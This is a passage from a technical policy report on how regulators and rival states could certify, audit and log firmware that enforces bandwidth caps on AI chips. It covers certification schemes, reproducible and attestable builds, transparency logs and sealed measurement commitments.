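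A government laboratory doesn't depend on the vendor's money. Chen and colleagues point out that a government authority could also judge whether a configuration complies with the law. However, the laboratory's government might prefer to keep a flaw secret and exploit it. A foreign vendor would have good reason not to hand over its source code.

Britain found a partial way around this problem with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. In 2010, Huawei opened a centre in England where staff with British security clearance examined its code. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, and a board led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later supervised it. In 2018, the board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not confirm that the code it examined matched the software in use. A Chinese laboratory could examine American chip firmware under a similar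 arrangement, if the vendor and the US government allowed it.

Private laboratories are used to handling secret code under contract, but they have an incentive to please the vendors that pay them because they want repeat business. A regulator could weaken this incentive by collecting the fee itself and choosing the laboratory.

A body of several states might be the most acceptable certifier in principle, but Petrie and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to find or create a third party that all major powers would trust with inspections. Their flexHEG proposal would let a quorum of states approve firmware updates, but someone would still have to examine the updates first.

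When the sides agree on a list, as in the 2008 protocol, each relies on its own experts. The side that doesn't make the chips still needs access to the source code. Without it, that side can only test the firmware from the outside before approving it.

| Certifier | Access to source code | Independence | Likely speed | Acceptable to a country that distrusts the vendor's government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
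| Chip vendor | Complete | None | Same day | Hardly |
| Government laboratory | Depends on the law and on how much the vendor needs the market | From the vendor, but not from its own government | Months | Only if the laboratory is that country's own |
| Accredited private laboratory | Under contract | Limited if the vendor chooses and pays | Weeks to months | Perhaps, in a neutral country |
| Body of several states | Difficult, because vendors would fear leaks to every member | Good if no member dominates | Probably slow | Yes, if the country has a real say |
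| Agreed list | Each side needs its own | Each side trusts only itself | That of the slower side | Yes |

### Common Criteria and FIPS 140

In most existing certification schemes, private laboratories work under some form of supervision. Under Common Criteria, the vendor usually pays a laboratory to evaluate a product, and a national authority checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The vendor states which security claims it wants evaluated, or adopts a *protection profile*, a standard set of requirements for a type of product. A profile could include a bandwidth cap. Chen and colleagues suggest that the parties to an attestation scheme agree on such profiles together, to avoid having too many different properties.

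About 30 countries recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates, though generally only for the less demanding levels of evaluation. China and Russia don't belong to this arrangement. Each certificate applies to one version of a product. For a minor change, the vendor can submit an analysis of its effects, but a major change requires a new evaluation.

FIPS 140 is a narrower US government standard that covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts and signs data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme jointly with Canada. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, an accredited laboratory tests the module under a contract with the vendor, then sends NIST its documents and a signed letter recommending validation. For many submissions, NIST must receive a fee before it continues. Its reviewers then send the laboratory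 questions, which may lead to more tests, and issue a certificate once the review is complete. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe this as validating "third-party assertions", so the government mostly checks the laboratory's evidence rather than repeating its work.

At least one AI chip has passed FIPS 140 validation. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that the H100 received certificate 5446 at Level 2, the second of four levels. Corsec is the consultancy that helped NVIDIA with the process. The certificate shows that NVIDIA will let outsiders examine part of a GPU, but FIPS 140 doesn't set requirements for the speed of a chip's links.

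### Signed firmware reviews under S.A.F.E.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, runs a review programme specifically for firmware. The group says that before the programme, buyers often commissioned a single review when they bought a device, and nobody noticed flaws that later updates introduced. Its *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), or S.A.F.E., therefore requires a review of every production version.

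The vendor selects a reviewer from a list of approved companies and agrees the scope with it. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the process from the point of view of NCC Group, one of these companies. The reviewer gets circuit diagrams, internal design documents and access to the vendor's engineers, and reads the source code. Depending on the agreed scope, it may also examine how the components interact and whether the device resists physical attacks. The vendor then fixes the problems, and the reviewer checks the fixes.

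The reviewer gives the vendor a detailed confidential report and can also produce a short one for publication. The short report is machine-readable and cryptographically signed by the reviewer. It identifies the firmware by its hash and lists each vulnerability with a severity score. In the notation cert(sk, S, P), the report is signed with a key sk and identifies a configuration S, but it states no property P. S.A.F.E. does not pass or fail firmware, and a report can endorse a review even if the firmware still has known flaws.

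The Open Compute Project's newer security requirements, called S.O.L.I.D., could supply part of what is missing. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains that a S.A.F.E. review against these requirements can confirm compliance, whereas an ordinary report confirms only that a review took place. The group could write a similar requirement for a bandwidth cap. Keysight, another approved reviewer, says S.A.F.E. is also moving from hashes of firmware files to the measurements that a running device reports. A verifier could compare these directly with an attestation report, even if the vendor had repackaged the file.

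A regulator would have to change the publication rules. Kondziela and colleagues say the reviewer publishes nothing unless the vendor asks, so a vendor can withhold a bad result. The vendor can also leave an unfixed vulnerability out of the public report, typically for up to 90 days. If that vulnerability let an operator lift the cap, the regulator would be relying on a report that omitted a problem its author knew about.

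Several products have gone through the S.A.F.E. programme. AMI (2025), a maker of server firmware, says it completed two audits. IOActive (2026), another reviewer, refers to a published report on an SK hynix storage drive. Keysight lists GPUs and other accelerators among the devices the programme covers, but it isn't clear whether any AI accelerator has a published report.

The closest known case may be Caliptra, an open-source security component that designers can build into data-centre chips. Two consultants from NCC Group (2023) spent 30 person-days reviewing it, followed by a retest. They found 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team fixed before publication. A review of a whole GPU would presumably take much longer.

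### How long a certificate takes

The FIPS 140 queue used to be notoriously long. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* puts the government wait in May 2024 at 728 days for modules under the current version of the standard, 140-3. Lawlor (2025), who works at a testing laboratory, counted 236 modules in process that September and estimated that the whole programme had about 15 people to handle them.

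The queue has since become much shorter. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) for 20 November includes 183 modules, of which 13 are visibly waiting for a review to start. Nine of those had been waiting since late October or November. The other four are SK hynix storage drives, which had waited 11 to 15 months. The list doesn't include the reasons for those delays.

Individual cases show the same improvement. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for a security component in Amazon's servers records at least 377 days with NIST, from May 2025 to June 2026. The module waited 329 of those days for a review to start and spent the other 48 in the review and the questions that followed. According to sec-certs, an NVIDIA module for the newer Vera generation waited 22 days in 2026 and then spent at least 51 days in review.

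These figures leave out the laboratory's work, which can take longer than the government's. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* shows that the H100 entered the list of products under test in February 2024 and was still on it in August 2025. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months and can easily cost a vendor more than $200,000. The time estimate assumes a government queue of almost two years, so it is probably too high now.

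### When firmware changes faster than reviewers can work

Suppose the vendor in the invented example starts an 8-series of firmware and publishes a new release every 60 days. Each review takes 180 days, and the certifier has enough staff to review several releases at once.

| Day | New release | Newest certified release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| 60 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| 120 | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| 180 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
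| 240 | 8.4 | 8.1 |

From day 180 on, operators that want to pass stay three releases behind. In general, if a review takes T days and releases are R days apart, the newest certified firmware is between T and T + R days old, which is 180 to 240 days here. If the certifier has only one team, it falls further behind. After 720 days, the team has reviewed four of the vendor's twelve releases.

The delay is most harmful when a release fixes a security flaw. Suppose 8.2 fixes one on day 120 but isn't certified until day 300. Until then, operators must choose between firmware with a known flaw and firmware that fails the check. If the regulator raises its SVN floor on day 150 to exclude the flawed releases, no firmware will both meet the floor and have a certificate for the next 150 days, so all 10,000 chips will fail.

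An operator that installs the fix may also be unable to return to earlier firmware. NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading Hopper firmware from version 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier on systems that use its confidential computing software.

The numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic. SafeLogic, a maker of cryptographic software, submitted a module to NIST on 19 May 2026 (Archer, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, 2026). Six months later, NIST and the laboratory were still resolving comments on the module. Accelerator firmware can change faster than that. NVIDIA (2025) published release notes for its confidential computing software in August 2025 and revised them the same month because of a new VBIOS version. Accelerators also need urgent fixes. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) lists three vulnerabilities in a management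 controller on AMD's MI300X, one of them rated high.

A vendor could give the certifier its code before publication so that the review starts earlier. This would help with planned features, but not with a newly discovered flaw that the vendor wants to fix within days.

**Reviewing only the changes.** When a vendor submits a later version under S.A.F.E., it supplies the differences from the last endorsed release, and the reviewer concentrates on those. If such a review took 20 days, the newest certified firmware in the example would be 20 to 80 days old. But a change to the memory firmware might give it access to the registers that limit the links, so the reviewer has to look beyond the changed lines. The certifier should itself compare the source code of the two versions and repeat the full review from time to time.

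The vendor could make these reviews easier by putting the cap in a small component that rarely changes. The programming language Go similarly keeps its cryptographic code in a separate module. According to Geomys, the company that handles the module's validation, version 1.26.0 came out while version 1.0.0 was still going through NIST's validation process. Programmers can select the module's version, so they can keep updating everything else while they wait. A certificate for one component of a chip would be safe only if the certifier had confirmed that no other firmware could interfere with the cap.

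**Provisional certificates.** NIST introduced two-year interim validations to deal with its backlog. NIST says they greatly increased the rate at which it processes submissions, but Lawlor wrote in 2025 that they hadn't shortened the timelines much. Two years would be far too long for a bandwidth cap, since even a 60-day provisional certificate would have covered DeepSeek V3's entire training run. A regulator could issue provisional certificates only for urgent security fixes, require automatic tests of the cap first, and have the certificates expire after a week or two.

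**Expiry dates.** Researchers may find new ways around a firmware version's cap after it is certified, and an expiry date forces the certifier to check again. An expired certificate could still be valid for some uses. On 21 September 2026, validations under the older FIPS 140-2 were due to move to a "historical" list, which lets US agencies keep using those modules in existing systems but not in new ones. A regulator could similarly let old chips keep running on an expired certificate but refuse it for new clusters. All releases should have the same expiry date, because different dates would reveal which release a chip runs.

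### Who pays for a mistake?

Chen and colleagues assumed in 2006 that certifiers would be held responsible only for deliberate misconduct, not for weaknesses they missed. They described this as common practice in security and safety testing. Yet their protocol requires both the operator and the verifier to trust the certifier completely. The regulator would suffer the consequences of an honest mistake, and so would operators if their chips failed because the certificate was suddenly withdrawn.

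Making certifiers pay for every flaw they miss would be too strict. Nobody can promise that complex firmware has no flaws, and the damage from a broken cap would be hard to value in money. Laboratories would refuse the work, charge enormous fees or sign only very narrow statements. For the invented chip, for example, they could safely certify the per-link limit, which any firmware would meet.

Liability for negligence is a reasonable middle course. The certifier would have to pay if it skipped an agreed check or ignored a warning, but not if it did the work properly and still missed something. Medical devices provide a precedent. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, although the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that such certifiers have no general duty to inspect devices, but must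 act on evidence that something is wrong. A French appeals court found TÜV negligent in 2021. PIP had hidden the industrial silicone from the inspectors. A firmware hash would expose a similar switch of software, but not a change to the chip's hardware.

As a non-financial penalty, a reviewer can lose its S.A.F.E. approval if it loses control of its signing key or endorses firmware with a built-in password, even if it meant no harm. New reviewers start with a one-year probation, and later approvals last one to three years. Reviewers must have no ties to companies that sell vulnerabilities, a rule that would be awkward for a government laboratory close to an intelligence agency. Courts often can't hold foreign governments liable, so a treaty would need its own remedy for a state laboratory that signs false certificates.

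### Requiring several signatures

If a regulator relies on one certifier and then stops trusting it, every certificate it issued becomes doubtful. Requiring several signatures reduces this risk but can cause delays. For example, suppose each certifier has a 20% chance of missing a particular flaw and a 90% chance of finishing its review of a sound release within 30 days, independently of the others.

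| Rule | Chance that the flawed release gets a certificate | Chance that a sound release has enough signatures within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One certifier | 20% | 90% |
| Both of two certifiers | 4% | 81% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.8% | 72.9% |

The any-two-of-three rule handles delays best, but it lets a release pass even when one certifier warns of a flaw. If any certifier that found the flaw could convince the others, the flawed release would pass only if all three missed it, a 0.8% chance.

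In practice, the certifiers' mistakes wouldn't be independent. If they all relied on the vendor's incomplete description of the hardware, they might all miss the same register. Having several certifiers would help more if one proved properties of the code and another measured traffic on real chips.

Rival states would also care about who signs. If two of the three certifiers belonged to allied countries, they could outvote the third every time. A treaty could give each side a veto by requiring at least one signature from each. A side could then block urgent fixes by doing nothing, so the treaty could also set a deadline. After the deadline, a release with only one signature would get a short-term provisional certificate unless the other side had named a specific flaw.

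The certificate proof of 2006 would work with several signatures. The host would prove that the same commitment C matches a certificate from each required certifier, so its work would grow with the number of certifiers. Alternatively, the certifiers could use a *threshold signature*, in which each holds a share of one key and a minimum number of them must cooperate to sign. The regulator would then check only one signature, but might not be able to tell which certifiers had taken part.

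Either method would leave fewer releases for a chip to hide among, since only those that enough certifiers had approved would pass.

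## How can the certifier and the translator be audited?

A regulator that receives only "at most 400 GB/s: pass" depends on two parties whose work it doesn't see. The certifier examined the firmware, and the translator matched the chip's measurement with a certificate. Sadeghi and Stüble wanted participants to be able to detect misconduct by the certifier, but a signature alone does little to help them. As Imamura points out, the signature proves that the certifier signed the certificate but doesn't prove that anyone inspected the code.

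In the invented fleet, a pass could be worthless for three reasons:

- **Unexamined certificate:** the certifier signs for release 7.2 without examining it. The certificate may still be true by luck.
- **False certificate:** the certifier signs that release 7.5 has the cap, although that release has a command that lifts it. The certifier may have missed the command or may be lying.
- **False pass:** all the certificates are correct, but the translator reports the cap for a chip running 7.0, which has no certificate.

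An auditor needs evidence of how the certifier worked to show that it issued a certificate without examining the firmware. To detect a false certificate, the auditor has to examine the firmware again. Detecting a false pass requires comparing the translator's answer with the chip's signed measurements.

### Reproducible builds

Reviewers mostly read source code, but a chip runs the compiled file. If someone tampers with the compilation, an honest certifier can review harmless source code and still sign a false certificate. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders took over a software company's build server and added malicious code to its updates. They didn't change the stored source code, so reviewing it would not have revealed the malicious code.

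A *reproducible build* turns the same source code into the same file every time, so anyone with the source and the tools can repeat the build and compare hashes. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as timestamps, the order of files and the location of the build folder (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, *Attestable Builds*, 2025). The developers of Debian, a version of Linux, needed twelve years to produce their first fully reproducible system image.

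Firmware can also be hard to reproduce exactly. An image may contain a boot loader that the vendor signs during the build, and common signature methods need a new random number each time, so the signature differs between builds. Making that number predictable could leak the vendor's private key. Reviewers could instead copy the vendor's finished signature into their own build, if the build tools allow it.

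Reproducibility helps only if an independent party repeats the build. A treaty partner without the source code can't do that. Even a laboratory with the source may lack the compiler, which vendors sometimes withhold for licensing reasons.

### Attestable builds

Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the build in protected hardware that signs a record of what went in and what came out. They call this an *attestable build*:

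1. A protected virtual machine starts from a publicly available image, which the hardware measures.
2. A supervising program inside the machine opens a *sandbox*, a closed-off area for running untrusted code.
3. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions and sends their hash to the supervisor, which accepts this hash only once.
4. The build runs in the sandbox, which then sends the supervisor the hash of the finished file.
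5. The hardware signs the machine's measurements, the source hash and the file hash together.

The sandbox is necessary because build instructions can run almost any command. Without it, a malicious script could replace the recorded source hash with the hash of a harmless version.

The prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's service for protected virtual machines. It built five Debian packages that were still not reproducible, as well as large projects such as the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler, without changes to their source code. The extra time was modest unless the researchers used a hardened sandbox:

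| Where the build ran | Eleven projects in a row | Clang alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on an ordinary machine | 82 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Sandbox in a protected machine | 94 minutes (14% more) | 63 minutes |
| Hardened sandbox in a protected machine | 134 minutes (62% more) | 79 minutes |

Starting the protected machine added about 42 seconds. None of this would matter much for chip firmware, where a review can take months.

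Hugenroth and colleagues also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool that searches security protocols for attacks. It found no way to change the code or the finished file unnoticed, provided the protected hardware works as promised. The verifier therefore has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, whereas with a reproducible build it could trust its own computer instead.

Rival states could reduce this dependence by combining the two methods. They would run the same reproducible build on several protected machines, each with a processor from a different manufacturer. If all the hashes match, the result is reliable as long as at least one manufacturer is trustworthy, and the verifier doesn't need to know which one. Hugenroth and colleagues give Intel, AMD and Arm as examples. China would presumably want a Chinese processor in the group.

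Someone also has to check the image that starts the protected machine. *Kettle* (2026) describes a later attestable-build system that addresses this by making each of its own releases reproducible. According to *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026), Amazon's standard tool doesn't generally produce reproducible images for Nitro Enclaves, so the paper's prototype uses other tools. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores avoiding protected hardware by proving mathematically that a particular compiler turned the source into the file. Imamura considers such proofs impractical for heavy builds today.

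### Attestable audits

An attestable build shows where a file came from but not whether it enforces a cap. Imamura therefore adds an *attestable audit*, in which a second protected program runs automated tests on the same source code and signs the results. The tests could include fuzzing, static analysis, review by an AI model or formal proof checking.

The verifier connects the two certificates by comparing hashes. For release 7.2 of the invented firmware, with hashes shortened to four characters, the chain might look like this:

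| | Build certificate | Audit certificate | Chip's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the source code | 3f9a | 3f9a | |
| Hash of the build settings | b210 | b210 | |
| Firmware measurement | 77c4 | | 77c4 |
| Audit settings and results | | In readable form | |

If all three pairs match, the chip runs firmware built from the source code that the auditing program tested. If a vendor had harmless code audited but shipped something else, at least one pair would not match. The verifier also checks the hardware's signatures and compares the measurements of the building and auditing programs with their public releases. It never receives the firmware's source code or the compiled file.

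The building program has to calculate the measurement exactly as the chip will report it. Outsiders don't know which of an NVIDIA GPU's 64 records covers which file, so NVIDIA would have to explain this or supply a tool that calculates the records.

Checking formal proofs is probably the most promising use of the auditing program for a bandwidth cap. The vendor could give the program a secret proof that no sequence of commands raises the limit. The program would check the proof and sign a certificate that includes the exact theorem and its assumptions, without revealing the proof or the code. The regulator would still need to know whether the assumptions about the hardware are true.

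Attestable audits keep the code secret but reveal the version, because the verifier sees the measurement 77c4 and can recognise every other chip that reports it. If the operator wants to hide the version from the regulator, either a translator outside the regulator's control has to compare the hashes, or the operator has to prove in zero knowledge that they match.

Imamura's prototype is much simpler than the full design. It checks the syntax of a Python script and runs Bandit, a static analyser that looks for common security problems. Both checks run inside Intel SGX, an older technology that protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. The prototype produces a valid signed certificate for the script but omits the build step and the final comparison with a running device. Nobody seems to have tried the method on chip firmware.

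*Attestable Audits* (2025), a separate project with almost the same name, runs safety benchmarks on AI models in protected hardware and publishes the results in a public registry. It tests the models rather than the firmware of the chips that run them.

### How much an audit result is worth

An attestable audit largely rules out certificates issued without testing, because the program signs only after it has run the tests. But a test can run correctly and still reveal nothing about the property being certified. For example, a Bandit scan that finds no problems in a script is not evidence of a bandwidth cap. Imamura lets the relying party decide how much weight to give each result.

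Developers can also run many audits and show only the favourable ones. Suppose a fuzzing test uses random commands and has a 90% chance of finding the flaw in release 7.5. A vendor that repeats the test 22 times with different random commands has a 90% chance of getting at least one clean result. Imamura recommends that relying parties specify which audit settings they require. For fuzzing, the regulator could also choose the starting value for the random commands after the vendor submits the hash of its source code.

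The tools are another weak point. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into the programs it compiles, even when their source code is clean. A measured but malicious compiler would also defeat Imamura's scheme. Imamura therefore requires the building and auditing programs to be open to inspection, either as reproducible open-source software or as publicly available compiled files. A chip vendor that uses its own secret compiler would have to publish at least the compiled version.

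An audit by an AI model would need a GPU with confidential computing, and Imamura suggests one from NVIDIA. If the firmware under review also came from NVIDIA, the audit would depend partly on the company it was checking.

Researchers have used physical attacks to forge attestations from the kinds of protected hardware these schemes rely on. Imamura proposes having a neutral third party host the machines, so that neither a vendor that wants a false certificate nor anyone who wants to steal its code can reach them. Cloud companies are natural candidates because they tightly control access to their data centres, but an American cloud company might not seem neutral to China. Each side could host its own auditing machine and require matching results, but the vendor would then have to send its source code to both.

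Certificates can also become invalid when the auditing hardware goes through TCB recovery. The vendor then has to repeat the build and the audit on a repaired machine. If the build isn't reproducible, the new firmware file may have a different measurement, and the operator would have to install it on all 10,000 chips just to match the new certificate. With a reproducible build, the vendor only needs to replace the certificates.

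### Repeat reviews by a second laboratory

Automated tests can't replace the experts who read the code or measure traffic on real chips. A regulator can check their work by having a second laboratory re-examine some releases. Unlike requiring several signatures before approval, this doesn't delay new firmware, but a flawed release may be in use before anyone finds the problem.

Suppose a certifier has issued 24 certificates and three of them are false. If a second laboratory examines six of the releases at random, it has a 60% chance of picking at least one of the three with false certificates. If it also has a 20% chance of missing the flaw in each of those it picks, the chance of exposing at least one false certificate falls to about 50%. The regulator could do better by choosing releases that changed the code for the links.

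The second laboratory should work without seeing the first laboratory's report, because it might otherwise copy the assumptions in it. It should also pick its own tests, and it needs the same access to the source code and hardware documents.

A repeat review can show that a certificate is false but usually not why. The certifier may have done no work, or it may have worked hard but missed a command, and it would sign the same certificate either way. To help distinguish these cases, the regulator could require the certifier to keep its notes and test records. It could also have the vendor submit a test release with an obvious planted flaw. A certifier that approved this release either didn't examine it or isn't competent to do so.

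### Checking the translator

The translator's work is much easier to check than the certifier's because it involves no judgement. An auditor with the chip reports and the certificates could repeat it for all 10,000 chips with a simple program.

The auditor has to match each pass with a report from the same chip and the same check. In the proxy design by Poritz and colleagues, the nonce the proxy sends to the chip may differ from the regulator's, so the translator would have to record both. Otherwise, the translator could justify a false pass with an old report from when the chip still ran firmware 7.3. The auditor would also learn every chip's firmware version, so the operator would have to agree to the choice of auditor.

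The regulator can run some tests without learning which firmware versions operators use. It could install release 7.0 on a few chips of its own and send their reports through the translator. If the translator passed even one of these reports, that would reveal a serious fault. This test would catch a translator that was careless or had outdated certificates, but a dishonest one might recognise the test chips and cheat only for a favoured operator.

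The regulator can also check the translator by exact attestation, as Poritz and colleagues suggested for their proxy. If the translator is open-source software with a reproducible build, the regulator can read the code, build it and compare the result with the translator's measurement. The code should be short enough to review thoroughly. The translator could still return false passes if someone gave it a forged certificate or a false list of trusted certifiers, so the regulator has to check those too.

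### Public logs

A certifier that knows it has signed a false certificate might try to replace it quietly or deny that it ever existed. A *transparency log* makes this difficult. It is a list of signed statements whose operator can add entries but can't change or remove them without detection. Web browsers already use similar logs for the certificates that identify websites.

Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, generalise this idea to statements about any product, including firmware. Their design is the core of SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), an IETF project. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, the document became a Proposed Standard in June 2026. With property certificates, the process would be as follows:

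1. The certifier signs a certificate that names the certifier and the subject, such as a firmware release.
2. The log's operator checks the signature and any other conditions in its registration policy, which is itself in the log.
3. The operator adds the certificate to the log and returns a signed *receipt*.
4. The translator accepts the certificate only with a receipt, which it can check without contacting the log.

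Such a log typically uses a Merkle tree, which keeps the receipts short. The operator can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

A dishonest log operator might show one list to the regulator and a different one to the vendor. Independent witnesses can detect this by comparing what the operator shows them. Under a treaty, each side could run its own log and translators could require a receipt from both, which SCITT allows.

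A log doesn't prevent false certificates. Birkholz and colleagues write that an entry proves only who made a statement, and that issuers can make false statements or keep some out of the log, so the translator must reject certificates without a receipt from the log. If a certifier changes its mind about release 7.2, it adds a new statement about the same subject, and the old one remains visible. A second laboratory can add its own statement, even one that contradicts the certifier's.

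Hugenroth and colleagues suggest using logs to link source code, finished files, audits and warnings about new vulnerabilities. Independent monitors could then confirm that a file came from audited source code and that no warning applies to it. Imamura's audit certificates could also go into these logs. If the regulator issued only one starting value for each logged source hash, the log would show when a vendor kept submitting slightly different code to get a better fuzzing result.

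Logs can also provide evidence that a certifier signed certificates without examining the firmware. If a small laboratory signed 40 certificates in one week, the regulator would have good reason to ask how. The certifier could add a hash of its notes and test records to each entry. This would keep the notes confidential while preventing the certifier from inventing them after someone discovered a flaw.

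No single method detects all three failures:

| Method | Unexamined certificate | False certificate | False pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible or attestable build | No | Only if the firmware doesn't match the source code | No, but it can show which source code the translator runs |
| Attestable audit | Yes, for automated tests | Only if the tests can find the flaw | No |
| Repeat review | Sometimes, with the certifier's records or a planted flaw | Yes, if the second laboratory finds the flaw | No |
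| Check of the translator's records | No | No | Yes, if the records include the chips' signed reports |
| Public log | It can provide clues | It shows contradictory statements but not which is true | Only if the translator's decisions are also logged and someone checks them |

### Can a log be public while versions stay hidden?

A public log of certificates doesn't reveal which firmware any particular chip runs. Anyone could read that releases 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3 have certificates for the cap without learning that 1,500 chips run 7.1. The main risk is that the parties reveal the release by how they use the log. If the operator showed the regulator the receipt for the certificate it used, the regulator would learn the release. The translator should therefore check the receipt and pass on only the result. It should also download the receipts for all certified releases, because if it requested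 just one, whoever runs the log could see which release it needed.

A log of the translator's decisions needs more care. If the log recorded every pass under the same certificate with the same code, the public would see groups of 1,500, 3,500 and 5,000 chips. Anyone who knew roughly how popular each release was could guess which group ran which release. Each entry should instead contain a new commitment to the certificate, made with a new random number, so that no two entries look alike.

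Some vendors or governments may want to hide even the list of certified releases. SCITT lets them encrypt a statement or register only its hash. If outsiders can obtain the firmware, though, they could too easily guess what a plain hash stands for. The readable part of an entry includes the certifier and the subject, so the subject would need a neutral name instead of "firmware 7.2". Birkholz and colleagues warn that metadata can also reveal the order in which a vendor built, signed and uploaded its products. If a vendor released 7.4 on Monday and a new entry appeared on Tuesday, outsiders could connect the two. Adding entries in monthly batches would make this harder but delay urgent fixes.

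Hiding the list of certified releases also makes false certificates harder to expose. An independent researcher who finds a command that lifts the cap in release 7.2 can expose a false certificate only if the log shows that 7.2 was certified. For most purposes, it would be better to publish the list and keep secret only which chips run those releases.

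## Can exact measurements be sealed now and opened in a dispute?

A regulator that learns only whether each chip passed its check may later need the exact firmware versions, for example to investigate how a capped fleet completed a training run that the cap should have prevented. A public log of certificates doesn't record which chip ran which release, but each chip could make a sealed record of its firmware measurement at every check. The regulator would store these records without being able to read them, and the relevant ones would be opened in a dispute.

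Kursawe and Stüble proposed an early form of this idea, which Sadeghi and Stüble illustrate with a bank. The bank and its customer sign a contract that defines the agreed property. The customer's computer then sends its configuration encrypted with a trusted third party's public key, and the TPM signs the encrypted values. The bank knows that the configuration is genuine but can't read it, so it can't turn customers away for using Linux. If a customer later accuses the bank, the TPM's vendor or a court can decrypt the values and check whether the customer used the correct banking software.

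With this method, the bank can't check the property during the session, so Sadeghi and Stüble preferred a proof that the hidden configuration is on a list of certified ones. An AI chip could support both methods, because the operator can use the same signed commitment for a proof today and open it years later.

### Making a sealed record

For the invented fleet, a simple version with a hash would work like this:

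1. The regulator sends a nonce N.
2. The chip's security processor takes its measurement m, picks a new 256-bit random number r and calculates C = H(m ‖ r).
3. The chip signs C together with N, its identity and the time, and gives the host the signed record and r.
4. The operator keeps m and r and sends the signed record to the regulator, which checks the signature and the nonce and stores the record.
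5. In a dispute, the operator hands over m and r. The regulator hashes them, compares the result with C, and looks up m in the vendor's reference values to learn the release.

The regulator doesn't need to trust the chip's clock, because the chip must have signed the record after the regulator sent N and before the record arrived.

Without r, the regulator could identify the sealed measurement in a fraction of a second by hashing the measurements of releases 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3 and seeing which result equalled C. With r, it would have to try up to 4 × 2²⁵⁶ combinations. The random number has to be long, because ten digits would give only 40 billion combinations, and a computer that tried 10 billion a second would need four seconds. The chip also needs a new r for every record. If it reused one, C would stay the same until the operator changed the firmware, and the regulator could see the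 date of each update.

No AI chip is known to sign such a commitment, but an operator could seal the reports that NVIDIA's GPUs already produce, with no change to the chip. The operator's computer would hash the whole signed report together with r and send the result to the regulator. When the record is opened, the regulator would check NVIDIA's signature and look for its own nonce in the report. Until then, the regulator can't tell whether the hash was made from a valid report. An operator running 7.0 could send a random string and later claim to have lost the report, so the regulator would have to open some records routinely.

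### Who holds the key

The chip could also seal its measurement with a Pedersen commitment. Alternatively, as Kursawe and Stüble proposed, it could encrypt the measurement to an *escrow key*, whose private half a third party keeps for disputes.

| | Salted hash | Pedersen commitment | Encryption to an escrow key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can open a record | Whoever has m and r, normally the operator | Whoever has m and r, normally the operator | The holder of the escrow key |
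| Who can refuse | The operator | The operator | The keyholder, but not the operator |
| Effect of a loss | Without its r, a record stays sealed forever | Without its r, a record stays sealed forever | Without the key, every record stays sealed forever |
| Effect of a theft | Reveals the records whose r leaked | Reveals the records whose r leaked | Reveals every record |
| Use in zero-knowledge proofs | Possible, but takes much more computation | Well suited | Depends on the encryption method |
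| Effect of a large quantum computer | Probably none with a 256-bit hash | The operator could open a record as any release | Outsiders could read records made with RSA and similar methods |

Encryption also needs a random value. Without one, the regulator could encrypt each of the four measurements with the escrow key's public half, which everyone knows, and compare the results with the record.

The choice is mainly between an operator who can refuse to open a record and a keyholder who can open records secretly. Splitting the escrow key reduces the risk of secret opening. If five treaty members each held a share and any three could decrypt a record together, neither the operator nor a single member could block an opening, and no member could read the records alone, though three allied members still could. Cryptographers have designed escrow schemes in which every decryption takes so much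 computing that the keyholders can open a few records but not millions.

### Seals that have to last for decades

A sealed record has to stay binding for as long as anyone may open it. A Pedersen commitment might not, because its binding depends on the discrete logarithm problem being hard to solve. An operator that later got a quantum computer could open a record of 7.0 as 7.3. The chip can prevent this by also sealing the same measurement with a hash and signing the two together.

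Hash functions also become less secure over time. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, note that finding two messages with the same n-bit hash by brute force takes about 2^(n/2) attempts, while finding a message for a given hash takes about 2ⁿ. Older functions have usually failed because someone found two messages with the same hash, which is the easier task. Cryptographers had expected this of SHA-1 for years before anyone produced two different PDF files with the same hash. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions so that the seal stays secure if at least one of them does. Each side in a treaty could then choose a function it trusts.

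They also suggest making new commitments if doubts arise about a hash function. The operator has to do this, because the regulator doesn't know m and r. It would seal the same two values with a newer function while the old one still worked, and the values revealed at an opening would have to match both seals.

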